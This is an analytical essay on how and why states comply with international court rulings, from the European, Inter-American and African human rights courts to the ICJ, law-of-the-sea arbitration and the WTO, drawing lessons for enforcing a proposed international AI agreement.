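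States took longer to pay larger awards and awards in cases with more victims. In any given year, a state was about 80% as likely to pay an award of $136,000 as one of $50,000, and 76% as likely to pay when a case had three victims as when it had one. A larger number of victims slowed payment even more in countries with national reparations programmes, although Haglund and Parente had expected these programmes to help with large groups because they already have staff and procedures for paying victims. They suspect that officials get stuck working out whom the programme has already paid, and how much.

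Payment also varied with who the victims were. Compared with most other cases, states were about twice as likely to pay in a given year if all the victims were female, and about three and a half times as likely if all were children. Within a year of a 2020 judgment, Ecuador paid the family of a schoolgirl whom an assistant principal had sexually abused. A 2016 judgment had awarded far less to four foreigners whom police had arrested in a drugs operation, at least one of whom the police had tortured. Three years after that judgment, Ecuador had still paid only some of the four.

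Haglund and Parente did not find that states were generally slower to pay people accused or convicted of crimes. They did not count accused terrorists in this group, because governments often use that charge against opponents. In 2015 Peru's president, Ollanta Humala, said his government would not pay "a single sol" to people he called terrorists, whatever the court ordered.

### New laws

About a quarter of leading European judgments require a change in legislation. Parliaments might be slow to pass these changes because they resent foreign judges overruling them, or because legislating takes time. Resentment should leave many judgments permanently unimplemented, whereas the effect of slow procedure should fade over time.

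Stiansen's *Delayed but not Derailed* analyzes 4,536 leading judgments from the court's creation in 1959 to June 2016. States had complied with 71.5% of them by then. The paper uses a Cox model, a statistical method that compares how quickly different kinds of case close without treating those still open as failures. The model also accounts for the state's administrative capacity and level of democracy, the rights at issue, and the number of different types of measure each case needed.

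Stiansen's estimates imply that after one year, cases that needed legislation were closing at about 46% of the rate of otherwise similar cases, rising to 66% after five years and 78% after ten. Stiansen concludes that the need for legislation delays compliance without making long-term defiance more likely.

That seems broadly right, but the gap closes slowly and remained statistically significant for about the first decade. Some of the narrowing may also come from changes in which cases are still open. If the easy cases that need no legislation close early, the cases that do need it are later compared with the unusually hard ones that are left.

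Even a willing parliament can take years to comply. German politicians agreed that they had to comply with a 2009 judgment on keeping sex offenders in custody beyond their sentences, but they struggled to agree on the wording. Belgium took seven years to extend legal aid to more migrants without residence papers, because the government could not find enough support for its bill. Romania took twelve years to reform its defamation law. Parliament passed the main change in 2006, seven years after the judgment, but the Constitutional Court then struck it down.

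Britain is the best-known example of refusal. After losing a case on prisoners' voting rights in 2005, it refused to comply for more than a decade, although a modest amendment would have been enough. At the other extreme, Lithuania changed its law and complied less than two years after losing a case about the censorship of a children's book that depicted same-sex relationships.

Stiansen found that practical measures, such as building detention centres or recruiting judges, caused a delay similar to that for legislation. Executive decisions and changes in case law caused no detectable delay once he had accounted for the number of types of measure in each case. Compliance took considerably longer when a judgment required more types of measure, so a judgment that requires many types can be as slow as one that requires legislation.

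### Investigations and prosecutions

States comply least often with orders to find and punish the people responsible. Haglund and Parente cite a 2023 study by Pérez-Liñán, Schenoni and Morrison in which states in the Americas had complied with 10.7% of orders to prosecute and 64.2% of orders to pay compensation.

Many of these orders concern killings and disappearances from years or decades earlier, and often nobody has identified the perpetrators. Witnesses die and files go missing. A president who wants to comply also depends on prosecutors and judges, and under the rule of law cannot order them to produce a conviction. Some governments have little wish to investigate their own soldiers, but even a government that tries might fail.

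Europe has the same difficulty. Cases about the actions of security forces make up 11% of the leading cases under enhanced supervision. One group of these cases concerns deaths in Northern Ireland in the 1980s and 1990s and the United Kingdom's failure to investigate them properly. In 2025 the Committee welcomed a new British-Irish plan for these investigations, but the cases remain open.

### What shortens the wait

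In some judgments, the Strasbourg judges specify the remedy instead of leaving it to the state. *Directing Compliance?* (Stiansen 2019) found in an initial, raw comparison that states took 4.4 years longer to comply with these judgments than with others. The judges mostly specify remedies in hard cases, so this difference is weak evidence of whether specifying them works.

He then matched 134 cases with instructions to 118 similar cases without them, taking account of the kind of violation, the remedies needed and the state's institutions. In this comparison, instructions shortened the wait by about two years. That is a large effect, given that the median case in his data took less than three years. (The median was lower than the 4.5 years estimated for 2025 partly because his data end in 2016, when the Committee was closing cases faster.)

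The benefit of instructions depended on whether voters, courts, journalists and civic groups could hold the government to account. At the lowest level of accountability in the data, Azerbaijan's in 2016, instructions made no difference. At the middle level, they shortened the time to comply by about 1.7 years. Stiansen takes this as a sign that instructions work by giving people inside the country something precise to demand. The matching can't rule out unmeasured differences between the cases, but he got similar results when he compared only cases within the same state.

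The Inter-American Court calls governments to supervision hearings. Most are private and last about two hours, with the judges sitting at a round table without gowns and acting more like mediators. Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa studied 197 hearings held between 2007 and 2019, using a dataset of 1,878 court-ordered measures. Because the court tends to hold hearings on difficult measures, they compared measures that had a hearing with similar ones that did not. They also checked how the two groups had fared before hearings began.

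The estimates agree fairly well. A hearing raised the chance of full compliance that year by about three percentage points. In one model, the chance rose from 10.8% to 13.8%, which would cut the expected wait from nine years to seven if it lasted. The effect faded quickly, so a single hearing would be unlikely to achieve the whole reduction. Hearings had little effect where civil society was weak. Private hearings worked about as well as hearings in general, which suggests public embarrassment was not the main reason governments responded.

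### The African Court's record

Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. The calculation divides the number of dated findings of compliance by the number of open cases, and those findings are missing because states rarely report what they have done and the African Union has no agreed system for monitoring them.

The remaining evidence is individual examples. Burkina Faso reformed its defamation law, but Tanzania failed to end its mandatory death penalty. Both changes required legislation, so the kind of order cannot explain the different results.

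### Legal delay and the pace of AI

The MIRI draft gives an accused government hours or days to answer a complaint and admit inspectors, but it sets no general deadline for ending a breach. When Strasbourg judges have set deadlines for reforms, they have allowed months or years. A judgment that became final in 2025 gave Italy two years to deal with toxic waste in Campania. Another gave Croatia a year to create a procedure for parents who believe that hospitals took their babies for illegal adoption. The court once gave Britain six months to change its law on prisoners' voting, and Britain missed the deadline by years.

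AI models change a great deal in that time. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this horizon, measured largely on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026.

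All 27 enhanced-supervision cases closed in 2025 had taken longer than those twenty months. If METR's rate continued, the time horizon would triple in the six months a government has to file a European action plan, and grow tenfold in a year. Over 4.5 years it would double fifteen times, growing by a factor of more than 30,000. Progress could slow at any point, so this is not a sensible forecast. But progress would have to slow enormously before a remedy that took 4.5 years could keep pace with the technology it was meant to control.

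How long a government takes to comply with an order under an AI agreement would probably depend on what the order requires. Halting a training run or letting inspectors into a building needs only an executive decision, so a willing government could do either the same day. An unwilling one could take years to carry out an equally simple order. Azerbaijan needed no new law to release Ilgar Mammadov, an opposition politician whose imprisonment the Strasbourg court had condemned, but it refused to comply from 2014 to 2018.

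Making companies register their chips, or giving inspectors a right of entry, would often require legislation. The European record suggests that passing it could take several years if parliaments started only after a breach, so states would do better to pass it before the agreement took effect. An order to find and punish the people behind a secret training run would most resemble orders to prosecute, which states in the Americas hardly ever carry out in full.

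## Which states comply, and why

At the end of 2025, Norway had one leading case open in Strasbourg and Türkiye had 143. Both are parties to the same treaty and answer to the same Committee of Ministers, so the reasons for the gap must be mostly domestic. The table uses the Council of Europe's figures for 2025.

| State | Leading cases received since joining | Still open (share of those received) | Open five years or more (share of open cases) | Closed in 2025 |
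|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 29 | 1 (3%) | 0 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 218 | 7 (3%) | 3 (43%) | 2 |
| Romania | 342 | 84 (25%) | 48 (57%) | 31 |
| Poland | 224 | 57 (25%) | 21 (37%) | 3 |
| Italy | 257 | 79 (31%) | 36 (46%) | 5 |
| Türkiye | 454 | 143 (31%) | 78 (55%) | 7 |
| Azerbaijan | 71 | 53 (75%) | 36 (68%) | 0 |

The number of open cases is a poor guide to a government's willingness to comply, because it also depends on how many judgments the state receives. Türkiye has nearly three times as many open cases as Azerbaijan, but it has received more than six times as many cases and closed most of them. Azerbaijan has closed 18 in total. Britain and Poland have received almost the same number of cases, but Poland has eight times as many still open. The percentage of cases closed is a fairer measure, though it makes older members look better because their early cases have had decades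 to close.

A few states with many judgments also lower the European average. In a review of von Staden's *Strategies of Compliance with the European Court of Human Rights*, Hawkins (2019) notes that many states have compliance rates of 90 to 100%, while the rate across all judgments is only 56.7%.

A state's compliance can also change from year to year. Azerbaijan closed 70 cases in 2024, including four leading ones. In March 2025 it sent the Committee a submission, then stopped communicating about judgments for the rest of the year. Romania's record improved, from 11 leading cases closed in 2024 to 31 in 2025.

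### Courts and parliaments that can overrule a government

International human rights courts deal mainly with foreign ministries, which belong to the executive. If the executive doesn't want to comply, someone else in the country has to make it. Courtney Hillebrecht, a political scientist, makes this argument in an essay for E-IR. She writes that domestic actors enforce what the international courts cannot, and that they succeed where institutions are robust and politicians have an incentive to comply. In her data on more than 1,000 obligations from Strasbourg judgments, constraints on the executive mattered most for compliance.

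Lithuania, for example, responded quickly to the judgment on the children's book. Its Constitutional Court declared the offending provision unconstitutional, so the reform did not depend on the government's enthusiasm. Norway had to reform how it takes children into care. Its Supreme Court changed its case law, and parliament passed a new Child Welfare Act.

*Domestic Politics and the Effectiveness of Regional Human Rights Courts* (2020) finds that judgments from the European and Inter-American courts are more likely to be effective where the domestic judiciary is strong. It is hard to tell how much of this difference judges cause, because countries with strong courts also tend to be richer and more democratic, and their governments may already be more willing to comply.

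Strong courts can also work against compliance when they are not independent of the government they are supposed to restrain. The European Implementation Network reports that where politicians have shaped the top courts, judges sometimes delay or obstruct the reforms that the European Court of Human Rights requires.

### Willing governments that get stuck

Some governments mean to comply but lack the staff, money or organisation. Czechia, by contrast, received a wave of new judgments in 2024 and still carried them out quickly. The European Implementation Network credits a coordination office whose officials stop arguing the case once the state has lost it. In many countries, the lawyers who defended the government also write its action plans for carrying out the judgment.

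Romania's 31 closures may have a similar explanation. The Council of Europe links them to better-funded coordination, and at least 19 had been open for more than five years. If extra staff could clear that many old cases in a year, some had probably stayed open because of a lack of attention rather than resistance.

Wealth does not guarantee this kind of capacity. Italy is a rich democracy, yet most of the new violations the court found there in 2025 concerned the state's failure or delay in carrying out final decisions of its own courts. A government that is slow to carry out domestic rulings will probably also be slow to carry out rulings from Strasbourg.

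Other governments fail to comply fully because too many parliaments or parties have to agree. In one Belgian case, each of the country's parliaments had to adopt safeguards for complaints about whether an elected member had validly resigned or lost their mandate. By the end of 2025, all but the one in Brussels had acted. Bosnia and Herzegovina still reserved its presidency for people who identified as Bosniak, Croat or Serb, sixteen years after the court had condemned the rule. Changing the rule requires the consent of parties that benefit from it.

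This seems to conflict with Hillebrecht's finding, because a parliament that can restrain a minister can also reject the minister's bill. Both can be true if the effect of checks on the executive depends on what the judgment requires. Such checks help when a government has to stop doing something, such as holding a prisoner, but when it has to pass a statute, each additional body with a veto can stall the bill.

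Having few veto points does not ensure compliance. Hungary's governing party had a large majority for most of the period after 2010 and could change the law almost at will. Yet at the end of 2024, 74% of the leading judgments against Hungary from the previous ten years were still open, the highest share in the European Union.

### New democracies start faster and then slow down

Newer democracies have been especially keen to join human rights courts, which could reflect sincere commitment or empty promises. *Are New Democracies Better Human Rights Compliers?* (Grewal and Voeten 2015) tested this on more than 1,000 leading European cases.

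The court tends to give new democracies judgments that are harder to carry out, so a simple comparison of their compliance with that of old democracies would mislead. Grewal and Voeten therefore used an algorithm to match sets of cases from new and old democracies as closely as possible. They also allowed for differences in the capacity of bureaucracies and courts.

New democracies were initially quicker than established democracies to carry out similar judgments. This lead shrank the longer a judgment stayed open, and eventually the established democracies were faster. Grewal and Voeten argue that leaders of new democracies have good reasons to comply early, but when a leader resists, the country sometimes lacks the checks and balances to force compliance.

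This helps explain much of the other evidence. Willing governments need little constraint, so courts and parliaments make the most difference in the cases that remain after those governments have complied. It also means that a state's compliance in the first year or two is weak evidence of what it will do once compliance becomes inconvenient.

### Pressure from citizens, for and against

Supervision hearings in the Americas and detailed instructions from Strasbourg work poorly where civil society or public accountability is weak. In *Justice Lost!*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) describe the same limit for human rights treaties generally. The treaties help most in stable or consolidating democracies, or where civil society is strong, and may achieve little in the repressive states that need them most.

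Campaigners and human rights institutions sent the Committee of Ministers 225 submissions in 2025, concerning 30 states. But a violation can weaken the pressure to remedy it if it silences the people who would write these submissions. Azerbaijan's open cases include the jailing of election monitors, the disbarring of lawyers and violations of the rights of the journalist Khadija Ismayilova.

Elsewhere, public pressure works against compliance. Parente (2019), in *Past Regret, Future Fear*, argues that democratic governments that support human rights sometimes defy the Inter-American Court because they have limited capacity or because their voters may not want them to comply. Many of the court's orders concern abuses by soldiers under past dictatorships, and in much of Latin America the public still trusts the army.

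Parente combined the court's rulings up to 2014 with survey data on trust in the military. She found that leaders moved towards what the public wanted as an approaching election or the risk of a coup posed a greater threat to their hold on power. They became more likely to comply where people distrusted the military and less likely where people trusted it.

The link between elections and compliance disappeared in cases that did not involve the military, so it would be rash to treat it as a general rule about public opinion. It does undermine the assumption that more accountability to voters always means more compliance, since some voters would rather their government not pursue military leaders.

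### Doing the least that will close the case

Von Staden treats whether to comply and how to comply as separate decisions. He studied Germany and the United Kingdom closely. An earlier paper of his draws on a database of every Strasbourg judgment up to 2010, and its abstract appears in ECHR Blog's *Paper on Compliance with ECtHR Judgments* (2012).

Von Staden finds that norms mostly explain whether states comply. Liberal democracies accept that they have to obey the court. But when deciding how to comply, their governments look for the least burdensome change that will satisfy the Committee of Ministers, and use every available option to limit the effect at home.

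Britain's dispute over votes for prisoners shows how small the final change can be:

1. In 2005 the court ruled in *Hirst v. United Kingdom (No. 2)* that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated the right to free elections. It did not require Britain to give every prisoner the vote.
2. In February 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban.
3. In late 2017 the government announced administrative changes instead of a new law. Prisoners on temporary release would be able to vote, which ministers expected to affect about a hundred people at any one time.
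4. Britain completed the changes in September 2018. Parliament never amended the statute, and the Committee closed the case.

The end of the British case fits von Staden's theory almost perfectly. The thirteen years before it fit less well, since for most of that time Britain was refusing to comply rather than doing the minimum to comply. He could fairly reply that Britain never left the system and eventually looked for a way to close the case, but a norm that takes thirteen years to prevail would be of limited use against an urgent danger.

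Stiansen (2019), in *The Politics of Compliance with International Human Rights Court Judgments*, contrasts *Hirst* with another case Britain lost. In 2008 the court ruled that police could not indefinitely keep the DNA and fingerprints of people never convicted of a crime. Ministers had called the database vital to law enforcement, and the chief police officers' association reportedly urged forces to ignore the ruling. Britain nevertheless destroyed samples from the two applicants and others in their position, and amended the law. The reform was delayed, partly because the government and Parliament's human rights committee disagreed about its content, and in 2019 the changes for Northern Ireland had yet to take effect.

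Britain had much the same courts, officials and campaign groups in both disputes, so differences between countries can't explain why it reformed one law and kept the other. The politics of each issue must have mattered a great deal. Parliament, which is supposed to restrain the executive, was the main obstacle to reform on prisoners' votes.

Minimal compliance is not limited to liberal democracies. *Controlling the Narrative* (Kos 2023) describes Hungary's approach to the Strasbourg court after 2010 as subtle push-back, in contrast to its open resistance to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Money was evidently not the obstacle to fuller compliance, since Hungary paid 78 of the 82 awards registered in 2025 on time, a much better rate than the European average.

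The European Implementation Network thinks Hungary weighed the political cost of each reform. The government refused outright to relax those restrictions on minorities that appealed to its voters. Where a judgment threatened its control over judges, it preferred superficial or symbolic changes that left that control in place. Unlike Britain, which made a small change that was enough to close its case, Hungary often made inadequate changes and kept its cases open with a show of cooperation.

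### What a new government changed in Poland

If politicians' incentives matter so much, replacing the politicians should improve compliance. Poland became a test of this in December 2023, when a coalition led by Donald Tusk replaced the Law and Justice party, whose changes to the judiciary had led to a series of defeats at the European Court of Human Rights. The new government promised to restore the courts' independence.

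The number of open leading cases then rose from 46 at the end of 2023 to 52 at the end of 2024 and 57 at the end of 2025. Closures fell from 12 in 2023 to six in 2024 and three in 2025.

Judging the new government by these numbers is unfair in one respect, because Strasbourg judgments arrive years after the events and Tusk's ministers were receiving new cases about what their predecessors had done. The government also engaged with the process. In 2025, a deputy health minister went to Strasbourg to discuss the judgments on access to abortion.

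But the Polish government still faced obstacles, despite its good intentions. Several of the hardest judgments concern judges whose appointments the human rights court found defective, and replacing the appointment system takes legislation. The Polish president can veto bills, and both presidents who held office in 2024 and 2025 came from the camp opposed to the government. The Constitutional Court, which could strike down a reform, was also a subject of the litigation, because the previous parliament had irregularly elected one of its judges. The three leading cases that Poland closed in 2025 mostly needed only awareness-raising, such as making officials and judges familiar with the rulings.

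Poland did better on rulings from the EU's court in Luxembourg. The European Implementation Network counts it among the most notable improvers there, though delayed judicial reforms still kept it among the problem states. A new government can make progress quickly where ministers can act alone, but changing the law may take much longer when it requires the agreement of institutions filled by the previous government.

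### Who could make a government obey an AI agreement

Nobody has tested these explanations on an AI agreement of the proposed kind, so we can only infer how they would apply. The domestic bodies that enforce human rights judgments would probably help enforce such an agreement, but few could do so without preparation.

Courts could order a government to respect a compute threshold only if national law contained the threshold and gave someone the right to sue. A breach would have no obvious victim to bring a case, so that right might have to go to a regulator or to a company that was obeying the limit while a competitor broke it. Judges often defer to governments on national security, so military projects would be the hardest for courts to constrain.

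*Legislatures* could refuse money for a forbidden project and question the ministers responsible. Legislators would have to know about the project first, which is a reason to give a committee access to secret inspection reports. But legislatures can also oppose compliance, as the British vote on prisoners showed. A parliament that believed a rival country was ahead in AI might push a reluctant government to break the agreement.

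The MIRI draft requires each state to have a national agency to enforce the research ban. The Czech and Romanian examples suggest that a well-staffed agency would substantially help countries that wanted to comply. Large data centres are also fewer and easier to spot than police stations or prisons, so the administrative task should be smaller than most of those the Strasbourg court sets. Weak capacity would be the easiest problem for other countries to fix, since they could provide money and training, but neither would dissuade a government that meant to cheat.

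Bodies with a veto would slow the passage of the necessary laws but could then protect them, since a new government that wanted to abandon the limits would need their consent to repeal the laws. This is another reason to legislate before the agreement takes effect, though legislation would not stop a government from breaking the law in secret.

Civil society groups would rely on the few people with access to AI laboratories for information. Campaigners can visit a prisoner's family, but they can't count the operations in a training run. Protection for whistleblowers would therefore matter more than in most human rights cases, and would be least reliable in countries that jail critics. Parente's findings suggest that an approaching election could make compliance less likely if the armed forces wanted the technology and had voters' trust.

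Von Staden's work suggests that even law-abiding states would do only the minimum required. Under a ban on training above 10^24 operations, a company might train at 9 × 10^23 and work on getting more from each operation, with its government's approval. The state would be complying in full, so a numerical limit would need to be low enough to be safe even when everyone trains just below it.

In some states no court, parliament, agency or campaign group can overrule the leadership. China is the most important of these for an AI agreement. Azerbaijan is another. In 2025 the Committee of Ministers examined 15 cases or groups of cases against Azerbaijan and repeatedly appealed for dialogue, but no domestic institution could compel the government to answer. An AI agreement with such a state would have to rely on its leaders' own interests: the benefits other governments could offer or withhold,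 the chance of getting caught, and any fear they had of the technology.

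## How major powers respond to adverse international rulings

No human rights court can issue a binding judgment against the United States or China, the two states on which most proposals for international AI agreements depend. The compliance records of the European, Inter-American and African courts therefore contain no case that either country lost.

The United States could accept the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights but has not done so. President Carter signed the American Convention on Human Rights in 1977, but the Senate has never approved it. The Inter-American Commission can still examine complaints against the United States under an older declaration of rights, but the US government treats its findings as recommendations. China has no regional human rights court to join because none covers East Asia. It signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights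 in 1998 but has not ratified it.

Both countries have, however, lost cases that other states brought in other courts. The best known of these courts is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, which hears disputes only between states and only with their consent. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) counts 74 states that accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance. China is not among them, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s because of a case it was losing.

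### Nicaragua and the Security Council veto

In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in April 1984. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument in November, and took no further part. In October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

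On 27 June 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to three that the United States had to stop its unlawful acts immediately and compensate Nicaragua, according to the communiqué on the judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The court would set the sum if the two governments could not agree on one.

The United States rejected the June 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and kept funding the contras. Under the UN Charter, a state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States is one of five permanent members with a veto. It vetoed a draft resolution calling for full and immediate compliance (Security Council Report, *S/18428*). The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, then adopted a nonbinding resolution, *Judgment of the International Court of Justice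 of 27 June 1986* (1986), by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. According to Garay and colleagues, the Security Council has never used its power to enforce an ICJ judgment.

The dispute ended after Nicaraguans voted the government out in 1990 and elected Violeta Chamorro, whom Washington supported. The Inquirer's *Do great powers comply with arbitral rulings?* describes a bargain in which the United States would provide about $500 million in economic aid and Nicaragua would drop the case, which it did in 1991. Nicaragua had claimed $370.2 million in damages, according to The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?*.

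Both articles count this as compliance, which seems generous. The United States admitted nothing, paid nothing that it called reparation, and made the offer only once Nicaragua had a government it liked. It would probably have sent aid to Chamorro even without the judgment, but the judgment gave her something to trade for the aid and may have increased the amount.

### Avena and the limits of a willing president

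The consular cases did not involve national security, so they are a fairer test of whether the United States would obey an inconvenient ruling. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police who arrest a foreigner to tell the person without delay that they may contact their consulate. American police often failed to do so, sometimes in cases that ended in a death sentence. An optional protocol let the ICJ hear disputes about the convention. The United States had itself relied on that protocol when it sued Iran over the Tehran hostages in 1979.

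In March 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to hold off executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona executed him the same day. American lawyers argued that such orders, known as provisional measures, were not binding, but in 2001 the court ruled that they were.

Mexico's case, *Avena*, concerned Mexicans on death row. In March 2004 the court found violations in 51 of their cases and ordered the United States to review each conviction and sentence by whatever means it chose. The order was mild, since it did not require anyone's release and a review could end with the same sentence.

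The American response went in several directions at once:

- In May 2004 Oklahoma's governor commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, one of the 51.
- In February 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out the reviews.
- In March 2005 his administration withdrew from the optional protocol, so that no state could bring another case of this kind.
- Texas refused to follow the president's instruction.

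José Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death, asked the US Supreme Court to enforce *Avena*. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), six of the nine justices held that *Avena* created an obligation for the United States under international law but was not law that American courts could enforce. The president could not make it domestic law by himself. Congress could have done so but did not. The ICJ then ordered the United States to prevent the execution while it considered a further request from Mexico. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, and in January 2009 the ICJ found that the United States had breached its order.

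Many of the European governments that intend to comply but get stuck have the same problem, but here the delay was fatal. This is another reason for Congress to write any AI limits into law before an agreement takes effect.

### China and the South China Sea award

China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one party take another to compulsory arbitration over many kinds of dispute. The Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013. China refused to take part, and on 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled overwhelmingly for the Philippines. They rejected China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea. They also found that China had occupied Mischief Reef illegally, blocked Filipino fishing and oil exploration, and destroyed coral by building artificial islands. They did not decide who owned any of the islands.

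The day after the award, China's foreign ministry published a paper restating its claim to historic rights. Three years later, AMTI, a Washington research project that tracks the region with satellite images, divided the award into 11 parts in *Failing or Incomplete*. It found that China was complying with two of them and that China's position on another was too vague to judge.

China gave up little to comply with two parts of the 2016 South China Sea arbitration award. It stopped building islands in the Spratlys, the group at the centre of the case, after running out of room for new landfill. It also began to let Filipinos fish around the outside of Scarborough Shoal, though not in the lagoon. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative describes this as an apparent goodwill gesture to Rodrigo Duterte, the new Philippine president, who had played down the award. Duterte later said that he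 and Xi Jinping had made a verbal deal in which Filipinos could fish at the shoal and he would overlook Chinese fishing in Philippine waters. If so, China complied with one part of the award in exchange for Duterte overlooking its breach of another.

The concession at Scarborough did not last. The Straits Times' *A decade after historic ruling, Filipino fishermen say China drove them away* (2026) reports that fishermen from the nearest Philippine port no longer go there, even at night. They describe water cannon and cut anchor lines. Earlier in 2026, China put a floating barrier across the lagoon entrance, then removed it after Philippine protests. *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese ambassador in Manila called the award "thoroughly illegal" on its tenth anniversary.

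Bautista and Arugay accept in *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* that China "plainly did not" comply, but argue that the award helped make the law of the sea the main framework for contesting claims in the region. Philippine officials also credit the award with deepening the country's defence cooperation with the United States, Japan and Australia. Jay Batongbacal, a law of the sea specialist in Manila, attributes the new partnerships to China's behaviour, an explanation that seems at least as likely.

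Any harm the award has done to China has not been enough to change its policy. The pressure to comply was also weaker than it might have been. AMTI notes that international calls for compliance had faded by 2019 because the Philippines, which won the case, had stopped making them. Washington has since repeatedly pressed China to obey the ruling, according to *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing* (Gomez, 2026), although the United States has never ratified the convention behind it.

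### How Russia settled the Arctic Sunrise case

Russia, another permanent member of the Security Council, is the clearest example of a great power adjusting later. In September 2013 Russian forces seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship sailing under the Dutch flag, after activists protested at an Arctic oil rig. Prosecutors charged the crew with piracy and hooliganism. The Netherlands began arbitration, and in November the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone on board while the case went ahead.

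Russia denied that the judges had jurisdiction and did not comply with the order. But *Settlement of the Dispute concerning the Arctic Sunrise* (Oude Elferink, 2019) describes how parliament amended an amnesty bill at the last moment in December 2013 to cover the charges against the crew. President Putin said he had acted under Russian law and not because of the order. The Winter Olympics in Sochi, only weeks away, gave him another reason to release the crew. The crew went home, and the Arctic Sunrise left Murmansk in June 2014.

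The arbitrators ruled in 2015 that the arrest had been illegal, and in 2017 they set damages at €5.4 million. Russia rejected both decisions. In May 2019, the two governments announced a settlement. The terms are confidential, but Dutch press reports put the Russian payment at at least €2.7 million, half the damages awarded.

The joint statement by the Netherlands and Russia preserved each side's legal position, so Russia did not have to accept the ruling. But Oude Elferink shows that the statement used the arbitrators' language, saying that coastal states should tolerate "some level of nuisance" from protests at sea and must respond reasonably and proportionately. In *Settlement of the Arctic Sunrise case between the Netherlands and Russia*, Greenpeace welcomed this as confirming the substance of the ruling. That is partly true, but the statement left out the point on which Russia had lost,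 which was whether its coast guard could board the ship after breaking off its pursuit.

The sum and wording of this settlement show that the ruling shaped it. But the settlement came almost four years after the main award, and it concerned a ship and a modest amount of money. In March 2022, on the same day that the Council of Europe expelled Russia, the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but the war continued.

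### Trade rulings with a price attached

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the largest record of cases that the United States and China have lost. Unlike the other courts, it lets the winning government ask for permission to retaliate if the loser does not change its policy within a reasonable period, usually no more than 15 months. The winner normally retaliates by raising tariffs, up to a value that matches the harm.

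| Policy that lost | Winner and its leverage | What the loser did |
|---|---|---|
| US steel tariffs, 2003 | The EU had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods | Lifted the tariffs within a month of the final ruling |
| US origin labels on beef and pork, 2015 | Canada and Mexico won the right to retaliate by about $1 billion a year | Congress repealed the rules within two weeks |
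| US cotton subsidies, 2009 | Brazil won the right to retaliate, including against American patents and copyrights | Paid Brazil about $147 million a year from 2010, then $300 million in 2014 to end the dispute |
| US limits on online gambling, 2007 | Antigua and Barbuda won the right to retaliate by $21 million a year | Kept the limits |
| Chinese export limits on rare earths, 2014 | The US, EU and Japan could have sought retaliation | Ended its quotas and export duties in 2015 |
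| Chinese barriers to foreign card companies, 2012 | The US could have sought retaliation | Changed its rules slowly; American Express began processing payments in yuan in 2020 |

The United States lifted its steel tariffs less than a month after the final ruling, whereas Nicaragua waited five years for a settlement, partly because trade policy is easier to reverse than a war. But the beef labeling rules and gambling limits were both ordinary domestic regulation, and Congress repealed the labeling rules after Canada and Mexico won their case, while Antigua got nothing. The size of the threatened trade retaliation probably explains that difference better than respect for the WTO does.

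Even a large threat did not win Brazil full reform, and it received money instead. WTO remedies also apply only to the future, so exporters recovered none of their losses from the steel tariffs, which had protected American producers for about 20 months before they ended. Chinese compliance could be narrow too. China dropped its rare earth quotas, but in 2025 it introduced export licences for several of the same metals, this time citing national security.

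By December 2019, the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, had too few judges left to hear new appeals. Any member can block appointments to it, and the United States had blocked all of them since 2017. One US complaint, which Garay and colleagues quote from a 2020 report by the US Trade Representative, was that the body treated its own interpretations as precedent and so took over a power that belongs to the members.

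A government that loses a WTO case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that has no judges. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs it had imposed in 2018 on national security grounds. China, the EU and other members created a substitute appeals procedure in 2020, but the United States did not join.

This was the third time the United States had responded to unwelcome rulings by limiting future ones, after ending its general acceptance of ICJ jurisdiction and leaving the consular protocol. Each time it stayed in the underlying treaty or organisation, so the move was much less conspicuous than leaving an arms control treaty.

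### Whether great powers ignore international courts

The day before the South China Sea award, the political scientist Graham Allison predicted that China would follow precedent and reject it. His article *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016) argues that no permanent member of the Security Council has ever accepted a ruling that it believed infringed its sovereignty or national security. *International Law Is Under Siege in the South China Sea* (2017), published in The Diplomat, grants that the law of the sea tribunals have settled many ordinary disputes, but concludes that great powers can ignore them "with impunity".

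The National Interest and the Inquirer reply that great powers often publicly refuse to comply and adjust later. Besides the Nicaragua and *Arctic Sunrise* cases, the Inquirer cites India, which immediately accepted a 2014 award that gave Bangladesh about four fifths of the disputed waters, and Britain, which agreed in 2015 to consult Mauritius after losing a case about a marine reserve around the Chagos Archipelago.

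Each side has chosen a definition that makes its case easier. Allison's claim depends on how the losing government sees its own interests. If Britain accepts a ruling, he can say that Britain must not have thought its security was at stake, which makes a counterexample very hard to find. The Inquirer counts any settlement that satisfies the winner as compliance, even though a poor country facing a superpower may be satisfied with whatever it can get.

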